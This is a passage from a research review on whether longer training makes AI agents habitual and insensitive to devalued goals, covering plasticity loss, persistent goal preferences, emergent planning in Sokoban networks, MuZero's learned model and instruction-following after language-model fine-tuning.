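An agent trained for longer could respond later to devaluation without having formed a habit, because it remembers more outdated rewards. Suppose an agent predicts the reward at the first target by averaging all the rewards it remembers receiving there. If it has visited the target 1,000 times at a reward of 4, it will need more than 2,000 visits at a reward of 1 before the average falls below 2, the reward at the other target. If it has visited 10,000 times, it will need more than 20,000. Han and colleagues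 avoided this problem by updating the reward that their agent remembered.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) made the agent discard only its oldest memories of similar situations when new experience arrived. This substantially improved adaptation in versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2, which supports the explanation that outdated data causes the insensitivity. It also means a developer could fix this kind of insensitivity without shortening the training.

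Wan and colleagues found another possible source of inflexibility in a simple grid world. They compared three agents that planned with learned models and performed about equally well before the change. Only one adapted. One of the others had learned to predict what would happen two steps after each action. The second step depends on how the agent usually behaves, so its predictions reflected the practised route to the first target. This problem might well get worse with more training, which usually makes behaviour less varied, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

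The grid world also shows why total reward is a poor measure of sensitivity. An agent without a model kept going to the devalued target and collected a reward of 1 each time. The two planning agents that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and often collected nothing. The agent whose behaviour changed least therefore earned more than the two whose behaviour changed considerably.

None of these tests varied the length of training. In the original test, agents were trained until their internal estimates had settled, and Wan and colleagues required near-optimal performance before the change. The failures show that ordinary deep agents can be insensitive to a devalued outcome after full training, but not that the same agents would have done better with less training.

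How an ordinary agent responds to devaluation therefore depends on what it stores. A model-free agent with frozen weights should ignore an unannounced devaluation at every checkpoint, whereas one that keeps learning from a growing memory may take longer to respond the longer it has trained. The agents that Carvalho and colleagues review, which store predictions of the states they will visit, should adapt quickly to a changed reward after any amount of training, but not to a change in where their actions lead.

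### Language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 apply the distinction between habits and goals to agents built on language models. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated characters a memory of habits to make their daily behaviour more lifelike. They collected 571 habitual behaviours from earlier studies, and a language model selected some for each character and assigned each habit a strength between 0 and 1. An arbiter weighs these strengths against the expected results of goal-directed actions, and relies more on habit when a character is stressed or tired. The researchers deliberately did not model how habits form over time, so their system cannot show whether practice creates them.

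Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment in which one copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer before both face the same devaluation. As of late 2026, this remains a proposal, and the maze experiment by Han and colleagues appears to be the only one that has devalued an outcome in a neural agent after several lengths of training.

The closest recent result comes from *EVOKE* (2026), which tested game-playing language-model agents on 812 constructed pairs of decisions. The two decisions in each pair had the same situation, history and available actions but different goals, and no action that helped with one goal helped with the other. An agent solved a pair only if it ranked a helpful action first under both goals, which random choice achieves 0.3% of the time. The starting agent solved 19.5% of the pairs. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action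 that would have been right for the other goal, which suggests that it was responding more to the situation than to its instructions.

Further training made the agents less habitual in this sense. Adding examples in which the same situation came with a different goal more than doubled the share of pairs that the agents solved. The full method, which also trained the agent to rank better actions above worse ones, reduced errors that fitted the other goal to 6.4% of decisions, 4.3 percentage points lower than fine-tuning on good actions alone. The experiment did not devalue an outcome or compare short with long training on the same examples. But it suggests that a test of overtraining should keep the mix of goals constant, because extra training with varied goals could make an agent more sensitive while extra training on one goal makes it less so.

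## Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Han and colleagues' maze agents took longer to readapt after longer training, possibly because their networks had become worse at learning in general. Reinforcement learning researchers have described two such problems. Primacy bias is lasting harm from fitting the earliest experience too closely. Loss of plasticity is a declining ability to learn anything new after long training. An experimenter could mistake the resulting slow learning for a habit.

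### Overfitting to early experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the first problem with a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. The robot used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. SAC normally updates its networks once per environment step. In the test condition, the agent collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

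Many developers update an agent several times per step to get more out of each piece of data. The number of updates per step is called the replay ratio. A high ratio makes an agent rely more on its first experiences, which it already replays the most. If an agent stores every experience and samples them uniformly for a million steps, it will replay an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

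An agent controlling a running robot performed poorly when trained with nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings and fresh random weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced the weights in an agent's last layers with random values at regular intervals but kept its replay buffer. They reset the last of five layers in SPR, an algorithm for Atari games, and the last three of seven in DrQ, which learns movement from images. In SAC, whose networks are small, they reset every layer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

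On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with limited practice, resets raised SPR's score from 0.380 to 0.478. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, they raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762. These scores are averages of the middle half of the results. The 95% confidence intervals for SAC's two scores overlap. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. They made little difference on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

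The benefit of resets does not prove that overfitting was the cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) describe a rival explanation by Hussing and colleagues in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. Early in training, an agent has tried only a few of its possible actions and may greatly overestimate the value of the others. Because it learns each value partly from its other estimates, the errors can compound until the values diverge. Hussing and colleagues prevented this by limiting the size of the network's internal features. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the resulting agents could match agents that had not overfitted to early data, even after strong priming. They add that researchers have largely moved from early overfitting as an explanation to changes they can measure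 inside the network.

### Decline over long training

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, looked for a slower decline. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, with a new pair for each of 2,000 tasks. The tasks did not get harder. For each one, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new images. It classified up to 88% correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Their earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

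The researchers set the output layer's weights to zero before each task, so a leftover tendency to give the old answers is unlikely to have caused the decline. This makes the decline quite different from a habit.

In a second experiment, the network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. This task does get harder as classes are added, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one that they retrained from scratch at each stage. The continuously trained network was better at first, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

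They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

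A reinforcement learning agent can lose plasticity on a constant task because its own learning keeps changing what it has to learn. Klein and colleagues explain that changes in the policy alter the situations the agent meets, and changes in its value estimates alter the targets for later estimates. However, the long-trained ant could no longer walk, so its collapse is not overtraining in the sense that matters for devaluation.

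Dohare and colleagues prevented this decline with a method called continual backpropagation, which gives a few of the network's least useful units new random weights during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. A replaced unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. The method then protects the unit from being replaced again until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the picture pairs, a penalty on large weights also kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

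### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompanied the decline. The first was a rise in inactive units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the unit never contributes and receives no gradient, so training cannot adjust its incoming weights. In a long series of tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to 25% of the units were inactive after 800 tasks. With Adam, the most common optimiser in reinforcement learning, the figure reached about 60%.

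The network's weights also grew. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and almost unaffected by others, which slows learning by small steps. *SingularClip* (2026) describes another effect in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals that pass through them. In parts of such a network, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but an update of a given size then changes the direction of the weights only about a tenth as much. This slows learning as a lower learning rate would.

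Finally, the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its k-th independent direction. If activity is spread equally over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer like the second may be adequate for the current task but provides few distinct features for learning a different one.

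These three changes often occur together, but none of them reliably explains the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity in the digit experiment without worsening any of the three measures. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) constructed sets of learning problems in which feature rank, inactive units and weight size each correlated with higher plasticity in some sets and lower plasticity in others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that several mechanisms operate independently, so a network in which one is completely fixed can still lose plasticity through another. Klein and colleagues conclude that the field has found many correlations but has rarely established causes.

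### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The more recent *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, adds another candidate. It examines the curvature of the error, which describes how the error's slope changes as the weights change. When a network failed to learn a new task, most of the useful directions of curvature were already gone at the start of that task, which left gradient descent ineffective. This loss of curvature could be a more direct sign of trouble than the number of inactive units, because it concerns the new task itself.

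The older measures have also become harder to interpret. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that an inactive unit receives no gradient to counteract this shrinkage. Small weights can therefore mean that much of the network has stopped working, whereas earlier researchers treated large weights as the warning sign.

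Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity directly in SAC agents on three movement tasks. They trained the value network to match its own current output plus random changes, and recorded how much of the error it removed in a fixed number of updates. On the two harder tasks with noisy observations, plasticity fell most early in the million-step runs. For the running quadruped with the noisiest observations, the agent's value estimates also grew out of control, and training never recovered. Noise had the opposite effect on an easier task, where agents with noisier observations stayed more plastic on average. If most of the damage happens early, two agents that differ only in how long they train after mastering a task may differ little in plasticity.

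The best evidence on language models comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which stores the model's vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English text, then on the same amount in each of seven other languages, and then began the cycle again with new English text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

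All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. Larger models first improved, because the other languages helped them with Vietnamese. The researchers summarise the start of the decline with a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size multiplies T by about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, but it is close to the point at which Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining impaired later fine-tuning.

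Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task, but the effects were small. Until it had trained on about 475 billion tokens, the 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese faster than it had at its first test. Again, no internal measure explained the results. The 12-million-parameter model's share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, yet its ability to learn Vietnamese kept getting worse.

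### Relearning an old task and learning a new one

All these experiments measured how well a network learns through weight updates. They don't show whether a frozen agent will respond to a message that its goal has changed, because such an agent can use only what its weights already encode. A network whose internal features had become too uniform might conceivably fail to distinguish the message from an ordinary one, but these experiments did not test this.

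Plasticity matters if the experimenter devalues an outcome through weight updates. A long-trained agent might keep pressing a lever because it never learned that the pellet had become worthless. The experimenter could detect this failed devaluation by measuring the agent's value for the pellet when no lever is available.

If the agent keeps learning after the devaluation, both a habit and a loss of plasticity can slow its recovery. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish between a loss of ability and a change in disposition, where a disposition is what an agent does when its abilities are intact. They count Nikishin and colleagues' agents as having lost an ability. To find out whether training has damaged an agent in general, they recommend testing whether it can still learn an unrelated task.

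That suggests a comparison with four conditions. Copies of an agent train either briefly or for much longer, then either relearn the original task after its outcome has lost its value or learn an unrelated task. The table gives invented numbers of steps the agents might need.

| Explanation | Devalued task, short training | Devalued task, long training | Unrelated task, short training | Unrelated task, long training |
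|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss of plasticity | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Early overfitting | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

A habit makes the agent persist in one old response, so longer training should slow relearning but not learning on the unrelated task. Loss of plasticity should slow both. If the agent has both problems, longer training should slow both kinds of learning, but relearning by a larger factor. Early overfitting slows learning in every condition, but it does not produce a difference between short and long training, because the damage occurred before the two copies' training diverged.

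The unrelated task should not present the same lever and reward a different action, because a habit would then interfere with learning. It also should not have too much in common with the original task, because longer training may then help, as it helped the larger language models with Vietnamese. A useful baseline is a network with fresh random weights, which Klein and colleagues use to define loss of plasticity. The copies should also start the new task with equivalent optimiser settings and stored experience, since either could slow an agent whose weights can still learn.

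Even the pattern in the first row would not prove that the agent had a habit. A replay buffer full of outdated rewards would also slow relearning mainly on the devalued task, as would a preference so strong that the agent hardly ever tries the alternative. The comparison can rule out a general decline in learning, but the experimenter still has to distinguish habit from these two explanations by other means.

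A technique called plasticity injection could provide a further check. It freezes part of an agent's value network and adds two identical new parts, whose outputs cancel because one is added and the other subtracted. Only the first new part can learn. This gives the agent fresh weights to learn with, without immediately changing its value estimates. If an overtrained agent then relearns as fast as a briefly trained one, lost plasticity was probably slowing it down. An ordinary reset could not show this, because it would also erase any habit stored in the same layers.

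The existing experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Han and colleagues tested relearning after different amounts of training but did not include an unrelated task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested how models trained on the constant mixture of languages learned something new after different amounts of training, but gave them no devalued task to relearn. Nikishin and colleagues kept the robot they primed on a single task whose rewards never changed.

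Nikishin and colleagues' priming experiment also differs from overtraining. The robot made 100,000 updates on 100 data points before it could run, whereas an overtrained agent keeps gathering new experience after mastering its task. An experimenter can vary the replay ratio and the length of training independently. Evidence that many early updates damage later learning therefore does not show that practice after mastery does too.

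## Old goals and learned planning in deep reinforcement learning agents

An agent may keep an old goal during later training even if it can still learn well. It may also come to plan less without performing worse. Either change could make an agent less sensitive to devaluation, and researchers have studied both in ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents, which have no built-in habit system. Their evidence on overtraining is indirect because none of these experiments devalued an outcome while preventing the agent from taking the action.

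### Goals that survive retraining

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in an 8-by-8-square maze. The object had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, but the maze changed in every episode. The agent saw an image of the maze, received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on a different object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight objects. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12.

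Each agent entered mazes that contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never rewarded a choice between two goals. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This check included another 190 agents, most of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

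Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents with a different first goal.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

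A general inability to learn probably doesn't explain the old preferences, although Brown and Young point out that these effects resemble loss of plasticity. In their learning curves, agents usually recovered quickly after the goal changed, and some hardly got worse because the new goal shared a feature they already pursued.

### How old and new values add up

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten numbers, which determine the value of each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability p that the agent reaches the object, when it is the only one in the maze, rises with v. For each stage of training, the model repeatedly adjusts the ten numbers in proportion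 to

(1 − τ × v) × p × (1 − p)

where v is the current value of the training goal and τ is a constant that the researchers estimated at 0.698. The adjustments stop when v reaches 1/τ, or about 1.43.

A simplified version shows why old values persist. If every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and training on one feature does not affect the others, the goal's colour and shape share each increase equally.

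| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red cross again | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

Training on the red cross does not reduce the values of blue and diamond, because neither feature appears in the maze. If the agent already values red, the value of the red cross starts at 0.72 and has to rise by only another 0.72, which is split between red and cross. The value of a cross therefore ends up half what it would otherwise have been.

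The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Crosses influenced later preferences most, and black influenced them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

### Order, repetition and length of training

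These results show that earlier goals matter, but they don't test whether longer training on a goal makes it harder to displace, because every stage lasted 3 million steps in both the main experiments and the appendices. The order of the stages had only a small influence overall. A version of the model that ignored order had an average prediction error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal.

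Eight of the two-stage agents trained on the same object twice, for 6 million steps in total. Comparing them with the agents that trained on that object once would be a small test of training length, but Brown and Young do not report this comparison. With only eight pairs and one random seed per agent, it could miss a modest effect. Brown and Young report that agents with longer and more varied training pursued more kinds of object, but this result does not separate the effect of length from the effect of variety.

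According to the model, the second stage with the same goal should make no difference, because the goal's value has already reached its ceiling. But the experiment cannot show whether this ceiling is real. Every stage was the same length, so 1.43 might only reflect how far the agents get in 3 million steps. If τ were 0, the value would keep rising as long as training continued, though more and more slowly. Brown and Young suggest that far longer training might make early values matter less, because some networks eventually replace a shortcut with a more general solution.

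The experiment also did not devalue the old goal. The blue diamond was absent from the second stage, so the agent had no evidence that reaching it had become worthless. Its later pursuit of blue diamonds shows that it had kept a preference, not that it ignored evidence of a change in value. A closer equivalent to a devaluation test would have to devalue blue diamonds before testing the agent.

### Avoidance after the penalty has gone

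In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) studied behaviour that continued after its original cause had disappeared. The agents could choose between two equally distant goals. The better one lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the other, worth 15% as much, was in the open. Ordinary agents chose the better goal 73% of the time. Agents that Prasad penalised heavily for having a threat in view never did.

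After Prasad removed the penalty and continued training, the agents still chose the better goal only 20% of the time. In another group, Prasad penalised the safe route instead and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. These agents chose the better goal 93% of the time when tested without any penalty.

The avoiding agents rarely entered the corridor, so they had little chance to discover that it no longer carried a penalty. In a different task, agents that had learned to stay on a tile that gave a repeated bonus left once the bonus stopped, since staying there gave them direct evidence of the change. This comparison suggests that access to evidence matters more than habit strength. Even a perfect planner would avoid the corridor if it wrongly believed the penalty still applied.

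Prasad started the persistence test from the most severely affected agents and did not compare shorter with longer original training. The result therefore does not show an effect of overtraining.

### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Some model-free agents learn to plan without a built-in planner. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that processes each position three times before choosing a move.

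The researchers trained linear classifiers that could predict, from the network's internal activity, which way the agent would later push a box from each square. To test whether the agent used these plans, they edited the activity in 200 puzzles where a box could take either a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. Edits to its third layer made it solve the puzzle by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

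Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how accurately they could read the agent's plans and how many more puzzles it solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures rose together, so the network seems to have learned to plan and to benefit from the extra time at about the same point in training. Training continued to 250 million steps, but this analysis covers only the early part.

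In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) followed a similar network through about 2 billion training steps, comparing its success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until 200 million. The benefit then stayed stable on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones.

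The decline on medium puzzles may simply reflect the network's higher success rate, although it also appears to fit the speed-accuracy theory. The network solved 47.9% of these puzzles after 100 million steps and 76.6% after 2 billion, which left fewer failures for extra thinking to prevent. If extra thinking always prevented a tenth of these failures, its benefit would fall from 5.2 percentage points to 2.3, even though it was just as effective as before. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the network became better at judging when to think.

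Performance on the medium puzzles was still improving, so this was also not overtraining on them. On the easier mixture of puzzles that the network trained on, success had levelled off at 99.2% after 1 billion steps and was 99.3% after 2 billion. The second half of training was therefore overtraining for that mixture, and thinking still helped on hard puzzles afterwards.

The network also sometimes gains planning time by walking in a circle without touching a box, and its plans improve faster while it does so. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so this deliberation carries the kind of penalty that the speed-accuracy theory requires. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Counting the circles at successive checkpoints, on puzzles the network already solves reliably, would test whether it deliberates less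 with practice.

Even so, the network had little opportunity to form a habit in Sokoban, because it trained on 900,000 different puzzles and a sequence of moves that solved one would usually fail on another. To create the stable conditions in which habits should form, a researcher could keep training the network on a single puzzle long after the network had mastered it, and then change which solution was best.

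### Planning towards a fixed goal

A network can plan well without being able to respond to devaluation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reconstructed how a Sokoban network forms its plans. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it can erase the last steps of a route that doesn't work. None of this requires it to compute the current value of reaching a target. In the 2024 study, the researchers also looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, although they had little confidence that none existed. With frozen weights, such a network would presumably keep planning routes to a target that no longer earned a reward, even if it had trained very little.

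Bush and colleagues tested how the network responded to changes in the route. When they added a wall that blocked a box's planned path, the network found another path in the examples they show. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter path, it sometimes kept its old plan. They suspect that the network stops searching once it has a complete plan. If so, it might also fail to respond when a different outcome becomes more attractive, but still respond when its planned outcome becomes impossible. They ran these tests on a trained agent and did not compare different amounts of training.

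Agents with simulated bodily needs might be more suitable for a devaluation test. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water while avoiding predators. The agents explored a new landscape and then returned to places where they had found food, although they had no separate model of the world. They could observe their own hunger and thirst, and eating beyond a certain level earned no extra reward. An experimenter could set an agent's hunger to zero, much as experimenters let a rat eat its fill before a test, and see whether the agent still heads for food. However, these agents learned under constantly changing needs, so longer training might improve their response to hunger.

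### What MuZero's learned model can evaluate

Planning can also fail because an agent's predictions are wrong. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model from experience and uses it to search ahead before each action. The model predicts the rewards that will follow a sequence of actions, but it is not trained to reproduce what the agent would see. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the video game Breakout, and saved them at several points in training.

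At each checkpoint, they went through every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task, from a sample of states. They compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the actions would actually produce. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This relationship seemed to strengthen with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied and gave the model less experience of the alternatives.

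The gap in prediction error between familiar and unfamiliar actions can widen without the model forgetting anything. Suppose its average error early in training is 2 for familiar sequences and 3 for unfamiliar ones, and later it is 1 and 3. The gap has doubled, but only because predictions for familiar actions have improved. The researchers warn against comparing errors between checkpoints, since each agent visits different states as it learns. Testing every checkpoint on the same states and action sequences would show whether accuracy on the unfamiliar ones had fallen.

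Throughout training, MuZero got substantially more reward when it searched than when it followed its learned policy directly. But part of this advantage may have come from its separate estimates of future reward, and the search depended heavily on the policy. When the researchers removed both the policy's guidance and these estimates, searching with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout.

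The policy guides the search by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value. Apart from factors that are the same for every action, the bonus is

probability under the policy / (1 + number of times the search has tried the action)

If two actions seem equally good and the policy gives one of them a probability of 10%, the search will try the other about nine times before turning to it, or about 99 times if the probability is 1%. In the second case, a search limited to 50 tries would never examine the less practised action. Longer training could therefore narrow a search even if the model remained accurate.

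This narrowing could make an agent less able to replace a devalued outcome with a better one. But recognising that a practised action has lost its value depends on predictions about that action, and MuZero predicts practised actions most accurately. If its model included the new reward, an overtrained agent might stop valuing its usual action but fail to find a good alternative. Han and colleagues' maze agents may have had the same difficulty.

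## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Researchers can run something close to a devaluation test on a language model by fine-tuning it on one task until it performs well, then keeping the weights fixed and changing the prompt to ask for something else. In other experiments, researchers train the model again on new examples to see how easily its behavior changes. This is closer to the slow relearning of Han and colleagues' maze agents than to an immediate response to news about an outcome.

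### New rules after longer fine-tuning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give its moves as compass directions and then had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right".

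The researchers gradually increased the computation used for each kind of training and measured performance under both rules. The table shows the scores under the new rule. The navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Before | After more supervised training | After more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
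| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% looks like an overtraining effect, because the model could use the new directions at first but almost never did after more supervised practice with the old ones. Reinforcement learning on the same old rule had the opposite effect, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. However, the reinforcement learning set-up included feedback from an automatic checker, which an extinction test would withhold. The model could revise its answers after this feedback, and more rounds of checking improved its results under new rules.

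A low score under a new rule can mean that the model ignored the rule or that it failed to solve the problem. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities. They fine-tuned models on the card game and on Sokoban, always naming the Sokoban moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, and the researchers counted how often the models used the new names, whether or not the move was a good one. Early in training, the models usually used the new names, but their ability to follow the prompt then declined rapidly. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception because it still applied new card values some of the time.

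The models could still solve the puzzles. Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version of Sokoban in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The models succeeded about as often as in the original task. They were still choosing good moves and expressing them in the practised way, which is strong evidence that they were giving a trained response instead of following the instruction.

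Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed wording of the training prompts. The positions of the boxes changed between examples, but the list of moves never did, so the model could do the task without using the list. When the researchers replaced the four move names with random words in each training example, the models followed new names much better and still solved the original puzzles. Success in the fake version fell sharply, as expected if the models were now using the instructions. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original model also helped, but less.

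*EVOKE* similarly found that training with varied goals made agents more responsive to their current goal. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, supervised training generalises to new kinds of prompt if the training examples cover the required methods well enough, meaning that each method has a probability of at least 1/log K in training, where K is the number of possible methods. Developers who want a model to stay responsive might therefore do better to vary the instructions than to stop training early.

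These experiments come closer to showing an effect of training length than most of the evidence on neural agents, but they do not devalue an outcome, because solving the puzzle is just as desirable after the moves are renamed. The change is similar to the one in Oh and Collins's experiment, where people had to press a different key to get the same result. To devalue the outcome in Sokoban, an experimenter would keep the names of the moves and tell the model that putting boxes on targets no longer counts.

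It is also unclear whether the decline requires overtraining. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) followed a Llama model through supervised fine-tuning and found that its accuracy on changed tasks peaked and then fell while its error on the trained task was still shrinking. Reinforcement learning then restored much of the lost performance.

### Reasoning training and added instructions

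Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models worse at following instructions. They added requirements, such as avoiding commas or ending with a particular phrase, to 420 maths problems. The best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement in 50.7% of the problems.

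The researchers also trained four smaller models themselves, using about 18,000 worked solutions for the supervised stage. Instruction following declined most in Qwen2.5-7B. The maths scores are averages over five sets of problems that had no added requirements.

| Training | Met every requirement | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
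| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for the correct format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The model became better at maths and worse at following instructions, so its ability did not stay constant. The share of problems on which it followed instructions fell from 16.0% to 7.9%, or by 34 problems out of 420. In the other three models, supervised training reduced the number by only six to nine problems. All four models had followed few instructions before this training, so they had little sensitivity to lose.

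In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model three epochs (passes through the training data) of reinforcement learning and varied how long its responses could be. The model met every requirement in 17.1% of problems before this training, in 19.0% after training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and in 14.3% after training with a limit of about 8,000. They did not vary how long the training lasted, so the result concerns longer reasoning, which may simply put more text between the instruction and the answer.

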